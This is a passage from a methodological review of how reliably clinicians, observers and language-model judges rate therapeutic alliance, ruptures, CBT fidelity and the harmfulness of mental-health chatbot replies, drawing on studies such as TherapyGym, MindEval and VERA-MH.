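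The raters had also worked to align their judgments. Raue and colleagues' three graduate students met after every third session to discuss discrepancies. Li and colleagues' three raters had helped write the scoring guidelines. The four people who developed those guidelines needed three rounds of practice to raise their ICC from 0.53 to 0.66. Observers with only a manual and an hour's training would probably agree less.

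Raters agree much less on single items than on total scores. Andrusyna and colleagues had two raters listen to 70 recordings of cognitive behavioral therapy and fill in the short observer form. Their total scores correlated at 0.67, but the correlations for individual items ranged from 0.14 to 0.65, with a median of 0.42. The researchers describe their figures as typical of observer alliance scales. Adding up 12 items cancels some of the random disagreement, just as averaging several raters does. A developer who uses a single item, such as asking a judge whether the client trusts the counselor, therefore can't assume that it is as reliable as the whole scale.

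Observers may also agree because they share an outlook. All three of Raue and colleagues' raters had a background in cognitive behavioral therapy, and they scored cognitive behavioral sessions higher than psychodynamic ones (6.39 versus 5.82 out of 7). The cognitive behavioral therapists may have built better alliances, but if the raters all preferred the style they knew, their ICC would be just as high.

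### Agreement between clients and therapists

*A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) pooled studies in which clients and therapists had rated the same relationship. Across 32 data sets with 2,331 client–therapist pairs, the correlation was 0.36. If scores are normally distributed, then when one client reports a stronger alliance than another, their therapists put the two relationships in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tryon and colleagues had already corrected for the internal inconsistency of the questionnaires, so noisy items don't explain the disagreement. In Tichenor and Hill's data, from only eight pairs, the correlation was 0.09. Yet according to Raue and colleagues, the observers in that study agreed closely with each other on every observer scale Tichenor and Hill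 tried.

Clients also rated the alliance higher than their therapists did, by 0.63 of a standard deviation on average. The difference was 0.96 among clients with substance abuse problems and 0.24 among severely disturbed clients. *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (Igra, Lavidor and colleagues, 2020) later pooled studies of people with severe disorders. It reports a difference of −0.46 with a confidence interval of 0.31 to 1.1, but the interval doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of them must be wrong.

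Clients and therapists can give similar average ratings of the alliance yet disagree about particular relationships. In *Therapeutic Alliance*, a study that followed adolescent patients and their therapists for a year, the two groups' average scores never differed significantly, but the correlations between their scores ranged only from 0.09 to 0.24. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* reports that when a client felt an unusually strong alliance with a therapist, the therapist did not reliably feel the same about that client (r = 0.14). Agreement was higher in *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a small pilot study that found a correlation of 0.52.

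Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questionnaires. *Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients' alliance* points out that the WAI asks therapists for their own view of the alliance, while the Helping Alliance Questionnaire asks them to estimate the patient's view. In Tryon and colleagues' meta-analysis, clients' ratings exceeded therapists' by 0.65 of a standard deviation on the WAI but by only 0.17 on the Helping Alliance Questionnaire. Therapists may know that clients see the alliance more positively than they do, and adjust for this when asked to estimate the client's view. This evidence is thin, though, because a single sample supplied two-thirds of the Helping Alliance Questionnaire ratings.

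### What observers miss

Observers' scores don't match the participants' scores well either. *Focus on therapeutic alliance* compares six alliance measures in people receiving treatment for substance dependence. It reports acceptable reliability for all six but comparatively low correlations between observers' and participants' scores.

These results are compatible because observers have the same recording, the same manual and often the same training, all of which help them agree whether or not they are right about the client. Suppose the sleepless woman types "thanks, that helps" and closes the chat. Ten observers might all score the ending as a sign of a good bond. But she may have felt brushed off and thanked the chatbot out of politeness. (Her own rating could be distorted too, since clients may give the answer they think others want.)

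A transcript of spoken therapy removes still more information. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* found longer pauses in speech when patients pulled back, and an ordinary transcript may not record those pauses. The loss need not lower agreement among raters who all work from transcripts, because they all lack the same cues. The text-only ICCs in the table are not far below those from audio. A transcript of a chatbot conversation loses less because the conversation took place in writing, but it may still omit how long the user took to answer and what happened in earlier chats.

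A transcript can be hard to interpret without the client's history. A clinician interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) noted that a client's short answers might signal disengagement or might be how that client usually talks.

### Ruptures

A rupture is a moment when the alliance becomes strained or breaks down. *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* (Iovoli, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes withdrawal, in which one person becomes distant or vague, from confrontation, in which one person criticizes the other or becomes hostile. Ruptures are the closest thing to harm that alliance researchers measure, but they are not the same as harm. A therapist who notices and repairs a rupture can leave the relationship stronger, so a safety rater who fails every conversation with a rupture would penalize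 some good counseling.

Observers usually code ruptures with the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), which lists seven signs of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten ways of resolving a rupture. They normally code a session in five-minute segments. *Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS)* (Eubanks, Lubitz and colleagues, 2019) applied the system to early sessions from 42 cases of cognitive behavioral therapy. Agreement between coders on how often ruptures and resolution strategies occurred ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 (ICC). The confrontations they coded were strongly associated with patients' own reports of a rupture.

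Agreement is lower when coders have to say where a rupture happened, since two coders can each count four ruptures in a session without marking the same four moments. Iovoli and colleagues had four graduate students, after about nine hours of training, code videos of the first three regular sessions of 64 patients. The single-rater ICC was 0.72 for whether a segment contained any rupture. In *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, coders rated every 30 seconds, and the ICCs were lower, at 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal. These two ICCs are for averaged ratings, so a single coder would be less reliable. Withdrawal was the more frequent kind of rupture in Iovoli and colleagues' sample, so coders may have more trouble with the more common kind.

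*The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* reports that observers also find more ruptures than researchers infer from drops in patients' WAI scores. Observers may be noticing tension that patients overlook or forgive, but they may also be counting awkward moments that meant nothing to the patient. Researchers can't use reliability figures to tell the two apart.

### Machine ratings

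A model's alliance scores can be compared with clients' ratings, observers' ratings or neither, and good agreement with one group does not establish good agreement with the other. Goldberg, Flemotomos and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing in Psychotherapy Research*, used speech recognition to transcribe 1,235 sessions at a university counseling center and trained models to predict 386 clients' alliance ratings from the words alone. On sessions held back from training, the rank correlation was 0.15, enough to put two sessions in the right order about 55% of the time. Clients rated each session just before the next one, so their ratings also depended on memory.

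In Li and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 read the same 79 text sessions as the three human raters and scored the same 12 items. Its scores correlated with the raters' mean scores at an average of 0.39 when the prompt contained no guidelines, and 0.50 when it contained detailed guidelines and asked for evidence from the conversation. Another model, GLM-4, gave almost identical scores each time it rated a session (an ICC of 0.99), but its correlation with the raters' mean scores was only 0.47 with the same detailed prompt. The sessions came from only eight clients, so these figures are uncertain.

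In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clients' ratings from 793 sessions with 82 clients. They fine-tuned a small open model on the ratings and on explanations that GPT-4o drafted and experts edited. The table compares this model with GPT-4o and with the counselors who conducted the sessions. Error is the mean squared difference from the client's score on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row shows the approximate error from giving every session the average score, calculated from the spread of the clients' scores.

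| Source of ratings | Correlation: goals | Correlation: tasks | Correlation: bond | Error: goals | Error: tasks | Error: bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Same average score for every session | – | – | – | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

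The models' session rankings matched the clients' more closely than the counselors' did, but the comparison favored the models. The counselors had given their own view on the therapist form of the WAI, while the models had to predict the client's answers. The fine-tuned model had also learned from other clients' ratings. Its reported performance is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the best version of the model using the same sessions they tested it on. Even so, its error for goals and tasks is barely lower than that of always predicting the average score. GPT-4o did worse than this baseline on all three parts of the WAI, so its ratings give some indication of which sessions clients preferred but little of the scores they gave.

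The fine-tuned model's mistakes resemble those a human observer might make. One client arrived late and left early, but the model inferred a high level of respect from the client's polite language. Another first praised earlier counseling and then gave minimal replies, and the model put too much weight on the praise.

In *Interactive Agents* (2024), a language model filled in the observer form for real counseling sessions and for conversations between two language models, with no human ratings for comparison. The simulated sessions scored higher on all three parts of the form. For goals, they scored 6.05 out of 7, against 5.51 for the real sessions. *Interactive Agents* treats this as a sign of a stronger alliance. But a simulated client has no history with the counselor and may cooperate more readily than a real one. If the model doing the rating rewards visible cooperation, it would score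 the simulated sessions higher regardless of the quality of the counseling.

Researchers have tested automated rupture detection mainly against labels fixed in advance. The automated observer in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) detected 96.6% of major ruptures within two counselor turns. These labels came from the hidden state of a simulated client, so the result shows that the system worked as designed. The test did not compare the system with real clients or human observers.

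Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short chatbot conversations based on the 3RS, each containing one or more kinds of rupture. They asked 22 clinicians and trainees to read seven each and name the kind of rupture. Participants matched the intended label 55.8% of the time, while three language models released in 2025 or 2026 matched it for 90% to 100% of the conversations. With six broader categories, participants reached 73.4% and the models 100%. The models mostly linked explicit phrases to definitions, while the clinicians also considered how the exchange had developed and what was missing from it.

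The models' advantage may partly reflect how the test was built. Participants who knew the 3RS well matched the intended broader categories more often than other participants did (80.2% against 63.5%), but those with more years of clinical experience did not do better. In one conversation, the intended label was defensiveness, a form of confrontation, but all seven participants who read it chose minimal response, a form of withdrawal. They scored zero despite agreeing with each other, while all three models chose the intended category. Lee and colleagues had no client who could say what the exchange had felt like. Every conversation also contained a rupture, so the test could not measure how often the models would report a rupture where there was none.

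## Do raters agree on whether a treatment was delivered well?

Raters who train together and keep comparing their scores can agree closely on how well a therapist delivered a treatment, but equally experienced raters who work apart often agree poorly, even when they use the same scale and recordings. A reliability figure for treatment fidelity therefore depends on the particular group of raters as much as on the scale.

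### Adherence and competence

Muse and McManus (2013), in *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy*, argue that delivering a treatment successfully takes both adherence to its manual and competence, but a therapist can have one without the other. Suppose the sleepless woman starts cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Her therapist is adherent without being competent if they give her a form for recording her thoughts at night, as the manual prescribes, but never explain what it is for. Another therapist might talk skillfully with her about her childhood but deliver no CBT.

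Direct comparisons give little support to the idea that raters agree more on adherence than on competence, though adherence ought to be easier to judge because the rater mainly has to notice whether something happened. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites earlier ICCs of 0.79 for adherence and 0.81 for competence. The competence score had an advantage because it averaged 16 items, while adherence was a single item. For a trauma therapy, *A randomized controlled dismantling trial of post-workshop consultation strategies* cites one study with 97% agreement on adherence and another with 100% agreement on both adherence and overall competence. Both percentages could be high by chance if most therapists do most of what the manual prescribes.

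Agreement may depend more on how much a rater has to interpret than on whether an item is labeled adherence or competence. On the mentalization scale, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across parts of the treatment, and *Assessing mentalization in practice* advises caution when using a single rater for the parts that need more interpretation or seldom come up. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence* reports partly poor inter-rater reliability for a scale that combines adherence and competence.

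### Two fidelity scales

The most studied measure for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980. Its current form has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Some items cover general skills, such as understanding and collaboration, and others cover CBT methods, such as guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions lead clients to their own conclusions. Trials conventionally count a total of 40 or more as competent.

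The agenda item on the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) gives a therapist 0 for setting no agenda and 2 for setting a vague or incomplete one. A 4 requires an agenda that suits both therapist and client and names specific problems. For a 6, the agenda must also fit the available time, and the therapist must set priorities and follow them. Raters use odd numbers for cases in between. In the scale's instructions, for example, a very good agenda without priorities earns a 5.

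British researchers often use a revised version, the CTS-R. It has 12 items, while earlier versions had 13 or 11, according to *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001). Raters must also allow for patient difficulties that hinder the therapist, such as excessive avoidance, which adds another judgment to every score.

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code serves the same purpose for motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Raters usually take a 20-minute segment and count specific behaviors, such as questions and reflections of what the client said. They also rate the whole segment from 1 to 5 on broader qualities such as empathy, where 1 means the therapist pays little attention to the client's point of view and 5 means the therapist grasps what the client means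 but hasn't yet said. The counts are closer to measuring adherence, and the ratings are closer to measuring competence. Borsari and colleagues' coders, whose empathy ratings had an ICC below 0.40, used a related code.

### How reliable are competence ratings?

Researchers still quote a reliability coefficient of 0.59, found by Vallis, Shaw and Dobson in 1986, as the human benchmark for the CTRS. The early validation studies used modest amounts of data, mostly from a large depression trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Dobson, Shaw and Vallis (1985), in *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy*, had four experienced raters score 21 videotaped sessions, and the raters' scores correlated positively on every item.

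Later results vary too widely for a single number to represent human reliability. *The challenge of training supervisors to use direct assessments of clinical competence* (Loades and Armstrong, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of the scale and its variants, with ICCs from 0.40 to 0.98 and a median of 0.65. *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?* (Kühne, Meister and colleagues, 2019) looked at competence ratings more broadly but also found only 20 studies, and called the research sparse.

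Reliability can vary within a single study too. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, pairs of raters scored every fourth session with a German version of the scale. The ICC for the average of two raters was 0.74 for session 5 and 0.51 for session 13. The implied ICCs for a single rater are about 0.59 and 0.34.

*Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) is the most informative test of ordinary practice. Six tutors from one British CBT course independently scored the same 25 recordings of trainees' sessions. All were accredited CBT therapists who used the CTS-R routinely and met once a year to align their scoring. Their CTS-R scores had a single-rater ICC of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.62), which rose only to 0.52 when the tutor who agreed least with the others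 was left out. The tutors also tried a new scale that described specific therapist behaviors for every item. Its CBT part had an ICC of 0.39 and its general part 0.27, though the tutors had little training in it.

Because the tutors explained every score, Roth and colleagues could see why the scores differed. If a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some tutors averaged the two and others scored the best or worst example. If a therapist set up a technique properly but applied it to a side issue, some tutors gave a high score for the setup and others a low score for the choice of topic. Some tutors also marked a therapist down for missing an important theme that other tutors had missed too. Except for this last lapse of attention, these are disagreements about what the item should reward, and a more careful reading of the session would not resolve them.

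### Outside experts

Competence scores can affect how researchers interpret a trial. If a treatment does badly, its supporters can argue that the therapists delivered it badly. The NIMH trial compared cognitive therapy with other treatments for depression. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) note that although the study was expensive and thorough, critics still claimed that one of the treatments had been at a disadvantage. Competence ratings could settle such a dispute only if experts from different places gave the same sessions similar scores.

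Roth and colleagues describe two studies in which raters disagreed about how well a treatment was delivered. In a 2006 depression trial by Dimidjian and colleagues, the raters who worked together had an ICC of 0.94. It fell to 0.47 when the calculation included an expert from outside the team, although all the raters were experienced trainers and developers of CBT. Jacobson and Gortner reported in 2000 that two outside experts had almost no agreement with each other or with a rater from the research team (ICCs of 0.01 to 0.08).

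An ICC of 0.94 may mean only that two colleagues have learned to score alike. A reader can't infer from it how another team would have scored, or whose scores are better.

### What training does, and how raters drift

Rater training works largely by settling in advance what counts as evidence for each item. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) asked experts to evaluate specific things six therapists had done in a session. Experts whose views of those behaviors differed from the consensus also gave more discrepant competence scores. The team then piloted a standardized assessment with 14 therapists and reached a single-rater ICC of 0.89. That figure could be well off with so few therapists, but scores on the new assessment were related to four measures of the therapists' experience and qualifications, compared with only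 two for the older scale.

Raters in published trials often receive only modest training. In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, raters had ten hours of training and reached an ICC of 0.77 on 13 recordings that two of them had scored. Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022) simplified the scale instead. In *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, they cut the CTS-R to four items and had four psychotherapists score 15-minute excerpts. These scores agreed with earlier expert scores on the full scale, with ICCs of 0.71 to 0.88. Roth and colleagues warn that raters can reach the same score on a broad item for different reasons.

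Agreement can also decline after training. When the manual doesn't cover a case, a rater working alone settles it in her own way and then treats that decision as a precedent. Over time, raters who began with the same standard can end up with different ones, which researchers call rater drift. Many trials schedule regular meetings to prevent it. In *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder*, graduate students trained on four cases and then recalibrated every month.

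Raters on a team can also all become stricter or more lenient over time. Their ICC stays high when they shift together, so they have to rescore old recordings to notice the change.

The Beck Initiative, a program that trains clinicians in CBT, gave its raters a standard set of scored recordings and had them meet monthly to rate and discuss a session. Their ICC was 0.61 on 15 sessions, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*. That is higher than the 0.42 among Roth and colleagues' tutors, who met once a year. The difference is consistent with drift, but the two groups also used different versions of the scale and rated different therapists.

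The Beck Initiative's raters agreed on 14 of the 15 sessions (93%) about whether the score reached the pass mark of 40. Raters who differ by several points will still agree on which sessions pass if few score near 40. An ICC of 0.61 may therefore be good enough for a training program that only needs a pass or a fail, but scores with that reliability would be a poor basis for ranking therapists who all passed.

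### Machine scoring of adherence

Before LLM judges, which can start without rated sessions, researchers trained scoring systems on sessions that people had already rated. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, used clients' alliance ratings. Flemotomos and colleagues used the same approach to score CBT sessions from text and found promising agreement with experts.

*Assessing Mental Health Counseling Interventions with LLMs* (Naher, Langfus and colleagues, University of Central Florida and University of California, San Francisco) tested language models on what looks like an easy adherence task. The treatment was a program in which school clinicians teach parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The transcripts come from meetings where researchers trained the clinicians, so they contain no sessions with parents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 received the script for each part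 of the meeting and answered yes/no questions, such as whether the trainers had covered the content and whether the clinicians had practiced it in a role play.

Each model answered every question three times. Gemini gave the same answer in 96.7% of comparisons between its runs (kappa 0.85) and GPT-4o in 93.3% (kappa 0.79). But the models' majority answers differed from the human coders' answers on roughly 30% to 35% of items. In one case, two Gemini runs and the human coder marked a topic as covered, but the third run marked it as not covered because the trainers had left out or postponed some scripted elements. Naher and colleagues also found cases in which a model counted a topic as covered on very little evidence. Even yes/no questions about coverage therefore need a rule for how much of the script trainers must deliver.

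### TherapyGym

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used the CTRS to score chatbots. They generated 116 conversations between a simulated patient and one of seven language models acting as a CBT therapist, with five messages from each side. Two CBT practitioners, both coauthors, scored the conversations after watching training videos and discussing the scale. Both scored 23 of the conversations, and each of the rest had a single rater.

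The table compares how closely the two experts agreed with each other with how closely the best judge agreed with the experts. That judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with examples of each skill. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Skill | Alpha, two experts | Spearman, two experts | Spearman, judge and experts |
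|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | – |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviors | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CBT techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | – |
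| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The judge's average correlation was 0.56. Huang and colleagues describe this as the average over all 11 skills, but their skill-by-skill results cover only nine. They dropped guided discovery and CBT techniques because the experts agreed too little on them. Both skills are central to CBT, so the average leaves out part of what a fidelity score should measure. It is also the best result from three models and two kinds of prompt, which makes it slightly optimistic.

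Some judges scored much higher than others, which a rank correlation does not measure. Huang and colleagues used the judge's scores to train a small model as a therapist, then had three judges score the same 30 conversations with the trained model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.59 from Claude, 0.76 from o3-mini and 0.79 from DeepSeek-R1. The usual pass mark of 40 out of 66 equals 0.61, so the trained chatbot would fail by Claude's scores and pass by the other two judges' scores. All three judges rated the chatbot better after training, as did the two experts and an outside clinician who didn't know which version they were rating.

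Huang and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could score higher just by sounding like a CBT therapist. They added CBT terms to 320 conversations without trying to improve the therapy, and the average score barely changed (0.232 before and 0.228 after).

To see whether the judge worked on conversations between people, the researchers applied it to 133 sessions from AnnoMI, a public collection with labels for high and low quality. The judge scores a randomly chosen high-quality session above a randomly chosen low-quality one about 93% of the time. But AnnoMI consists of demonstrations of motivational interviewing, many of them made to show plainly good or bad counseling. In the better sessions, the judge gave high scores mostly for general skills (0.69 for interpersonal effectiveness, against 0.16 for agenda and 0.14 for homework). The test therefore shows that the judge can recognize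 good counseling when the contrast is large, but provides little evidence about whether it can measure the quality of CBT.

The same judge answered yes/no questions about safety. It flagged 21 of the 26 conversations in which the experts saw a failure to address a crisis, but also 31 of the other 71, for a kappa of about 0.28. Huang and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed violation worse.

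### Is 0.56 close to 0.59?

Huang and colleagues compare their judge's 0.56 with the 0.59 from 1986 and conclude that the judge recovers much of the human signal. But the 1986 coefficient measures how much people agreed with each other when they rated human therapists, while the judge's figure measures how similarly a model and an expert ranked short chats with simulated patients.

Some of the differences favor the judge. Its correlation doesn't fall if it consistently scores too high or too low. The seven chatbots also ranged from small models to large ones and varied widely in quality, which makes their conversations easier to rank than sessions by therapists who are all competent enough to join a trial. Other differences put the judge at a disadvantage. The 0.56 is an average of correlations for single skills, and a total score is usually more reliable than its separate items. Ten messages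 also leave little room for an agenda or homework, so raters have less evidence than in a full session.

The agreement between the two experts in the same study is a better benchmark. Their correlations with each other average 0.61 across the nine skills that the judge's average covers. The judge came fairly close to that, and on understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and strategy for change it agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. But the experts' figures come from only 23 conversations. Their correlation of 0.58 for agenda, for example, has a margin of error of 0.33 either way. The judge could therefore match a second expert or fall well short of one.

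### MindEval

Another benchmark, MindEval from the company Sword Health, measures general clinical skill rather than skill in one treatment. Its judge reads a whole conversation and scores five criteria from 1 to 6, including clinical accuracy, the therapeutic relationship and faults typical of chatbots, such as formulaic validation. Pombal's *Inside MindEval* reports that four psychologists checked the judge by independently scoring 60 conversations between a simulated patient and three chatbots. The conversations excluded imminent self-harm and threats to others, so the check doesn't cover the cases where a wrong score would matter most.

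The psychologists agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, ranged from about 0.12 to 0.37 between pairs of psychologists. Ignoring ties, two psychologists ranked two conversations in the same order 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they compared two chatbots that had talked to the same patient, they agreed on the better one 53% to 77% of the time.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a tau of about 0.38 with the psychologists' average and picked the same chatbot as that average 67% of the time. The judge falls within the range of human agreement, as Pombal concludes, but the bottom of that range is close to chance. Any reasonable rater should also match the psychologists' average better than one psychologist's scores. It is fairer to compare the judge's figures with how well each psychologist matched the average of the others, and Pombal describes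 the two as similar.

Pombal repeated the check with GPT-5, which tended to give high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to give low ones. The three models' scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the psychologists' scores. Pombal does not settle whether the models detected something the psychologists missed or the reverse.

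## Do clinicians agree on whether a chatbot's reply is harmful?

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results. In one, three psychiatrists scored single chatbot replies on broad scales and agreed little more than chance would predict. In the other, six clinicians answered specific questions about whole conversations and agreed well. The studies also differed in how they chose and trained their raters. An earlier trial of the six clinicians' rubric suggests that such choices strongly affect agreement even when the subject stays the same.

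### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. Each message gave a chatbot the chance to make one of ten harmful mistakes, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or encouraging an anxious person to avoid what they fear. For each mistake, the messages combined three levels of severity with three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answered all 90, for a total of 360 replies.

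Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience scored every reply on eight five-point scales, without knowing which chatbot had written it. Each point on each scale had a written description. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, discussing what the points meant and comparing practice ratings. The table shows how closely they agreed and the average score each of them (A, B and C) gave.

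| Scale | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
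| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by any usual convention. Across the scales, two psychiatrists gave a reply the same score only 31% to 38% of the time, depending on the pair. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

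The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where the mean absolute deviation between raters was 0.60 of a point. It was lowest, at 0.46, for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of the set. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they want a chatbot to be. The chatbots may also have handled ADHD more consistently well, which would reduce disagreement because raters have less room to differ near the top of the scale.

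### The boundaries scale

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, the scale for how clearly a chatbot communicates its limits and advises users when they need professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while A used 3, 4 and 5. In an interview afterward, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI and not a professional, which few replies included. C wanted the reminder because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom else they can consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

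Part of this disagreement may come from the wording of the scale, although Jafari and colleagues regard it as a conflict of values that better measurement could not remove. A reply gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It gets a 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. C apparently scored such replies by the missing disclaimer and A by the recommendation. If the researchers had asked two yes/no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the recommendation, A and C would probably have given the same answers, though they would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

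Alpha for boundaries was negative because the psychiatrists' usual scores were so far apart. If three raters each gave every reply a single fixed score, and the three scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5 even though no rater had ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, which suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. But the ICC is slightly positive, so their rankings were slightly similar on average.

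### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues describe C as the psychiatrist who found the replies least adequate and most harmful, but the claim about harm appears to be a mistake. C had the highest average scores on the two harm scales, and the paper states that higher scores mean more harm. The rubric in its appendix, which the psychiatrists saw on screen as they rated, has the opposite scoring. A severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale runs in the same direction. By that rubric, C saw the least potential for harm of the three.

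The rubric, in which a high score means less harm, is more believable. If a high score meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have rated a typical reply close to lethal while also giving it good marks for correctness.

With this correction, all three psychiatrists rated the replies close to the harmless end of the scale on average, and C, the hardest to satisfy on empathy and boundaries, was the least worried about harm. The low ICCs show that they disagreed about which replies were somewhat worse than others, not that one psychiatrist found the chatbots dangerous and another found them safe. Jafari and colleagues have released the ratings, so other researchers could check how often the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a reply was harmful at all.

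### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, each psychiatrist emphasized something different. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient with replies that were safe but limited. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe reply could be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C focused on culture and development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

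These outlooks fit some of the scores. A passed most replies that avoided harm and, as expected, gave the highest scores overall. But each outlook belonged to only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from a rater's general strictness or leniency. The psychiatrists also explained their scores after they had finished rating, so they may have mistaken a scoring habit for a principle. Nobody rated a reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individuals rating inconsistently, as the psychotherapists did in Kolochowski and colleagues' vignette study.

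Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning that experts disagreed this much in at least one carefully designed evaluation. Their data support that claim, but give much weaker support to the further claim that the disagreement cannot be reduced, because the psychiatrists had one training session and used a new rubric with some ambiguous descriptions.

### Six clinicians and the VERA-MH rubric

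Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH, a suicide-risk benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. They used 90 conversations in which language models played ten users talking to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. The users' suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. One psychologist and two counselors or therapists read each conversation.

The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of AI. The clinicians' answers to specific items, most of them yes/no, determined the rating for each dimension. They started with the faults that carry a high potential for harm. One "yes" set the rating, and the clinician moved to the next dimension. If all the answers were "no", the clinician checked for lesser faults, and a chatbot with none of those was rated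 "best practice". If the clinician saw no sign of suicide risk and no false alarm, all five dimensions were rated "not relevant".

Two clinicians gave the same rating in 83% of 1,350 comparisons, and the overall alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). They also agreed fairly well on serious cases. The published counts imply that when one clinician found a high potential for harm, a second did too between 74% and 88% of the time.

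Of the 322 ratings of high potential for harm, 278 were for the chatbot failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or safe, or failing to guide the user to help. Only two were for judgmental or overly validating language. The study is therefore good evidence that trained clinicians can agree on whether a chatbot took certain steps, but little evidence about whether they would agree on subtler harms.

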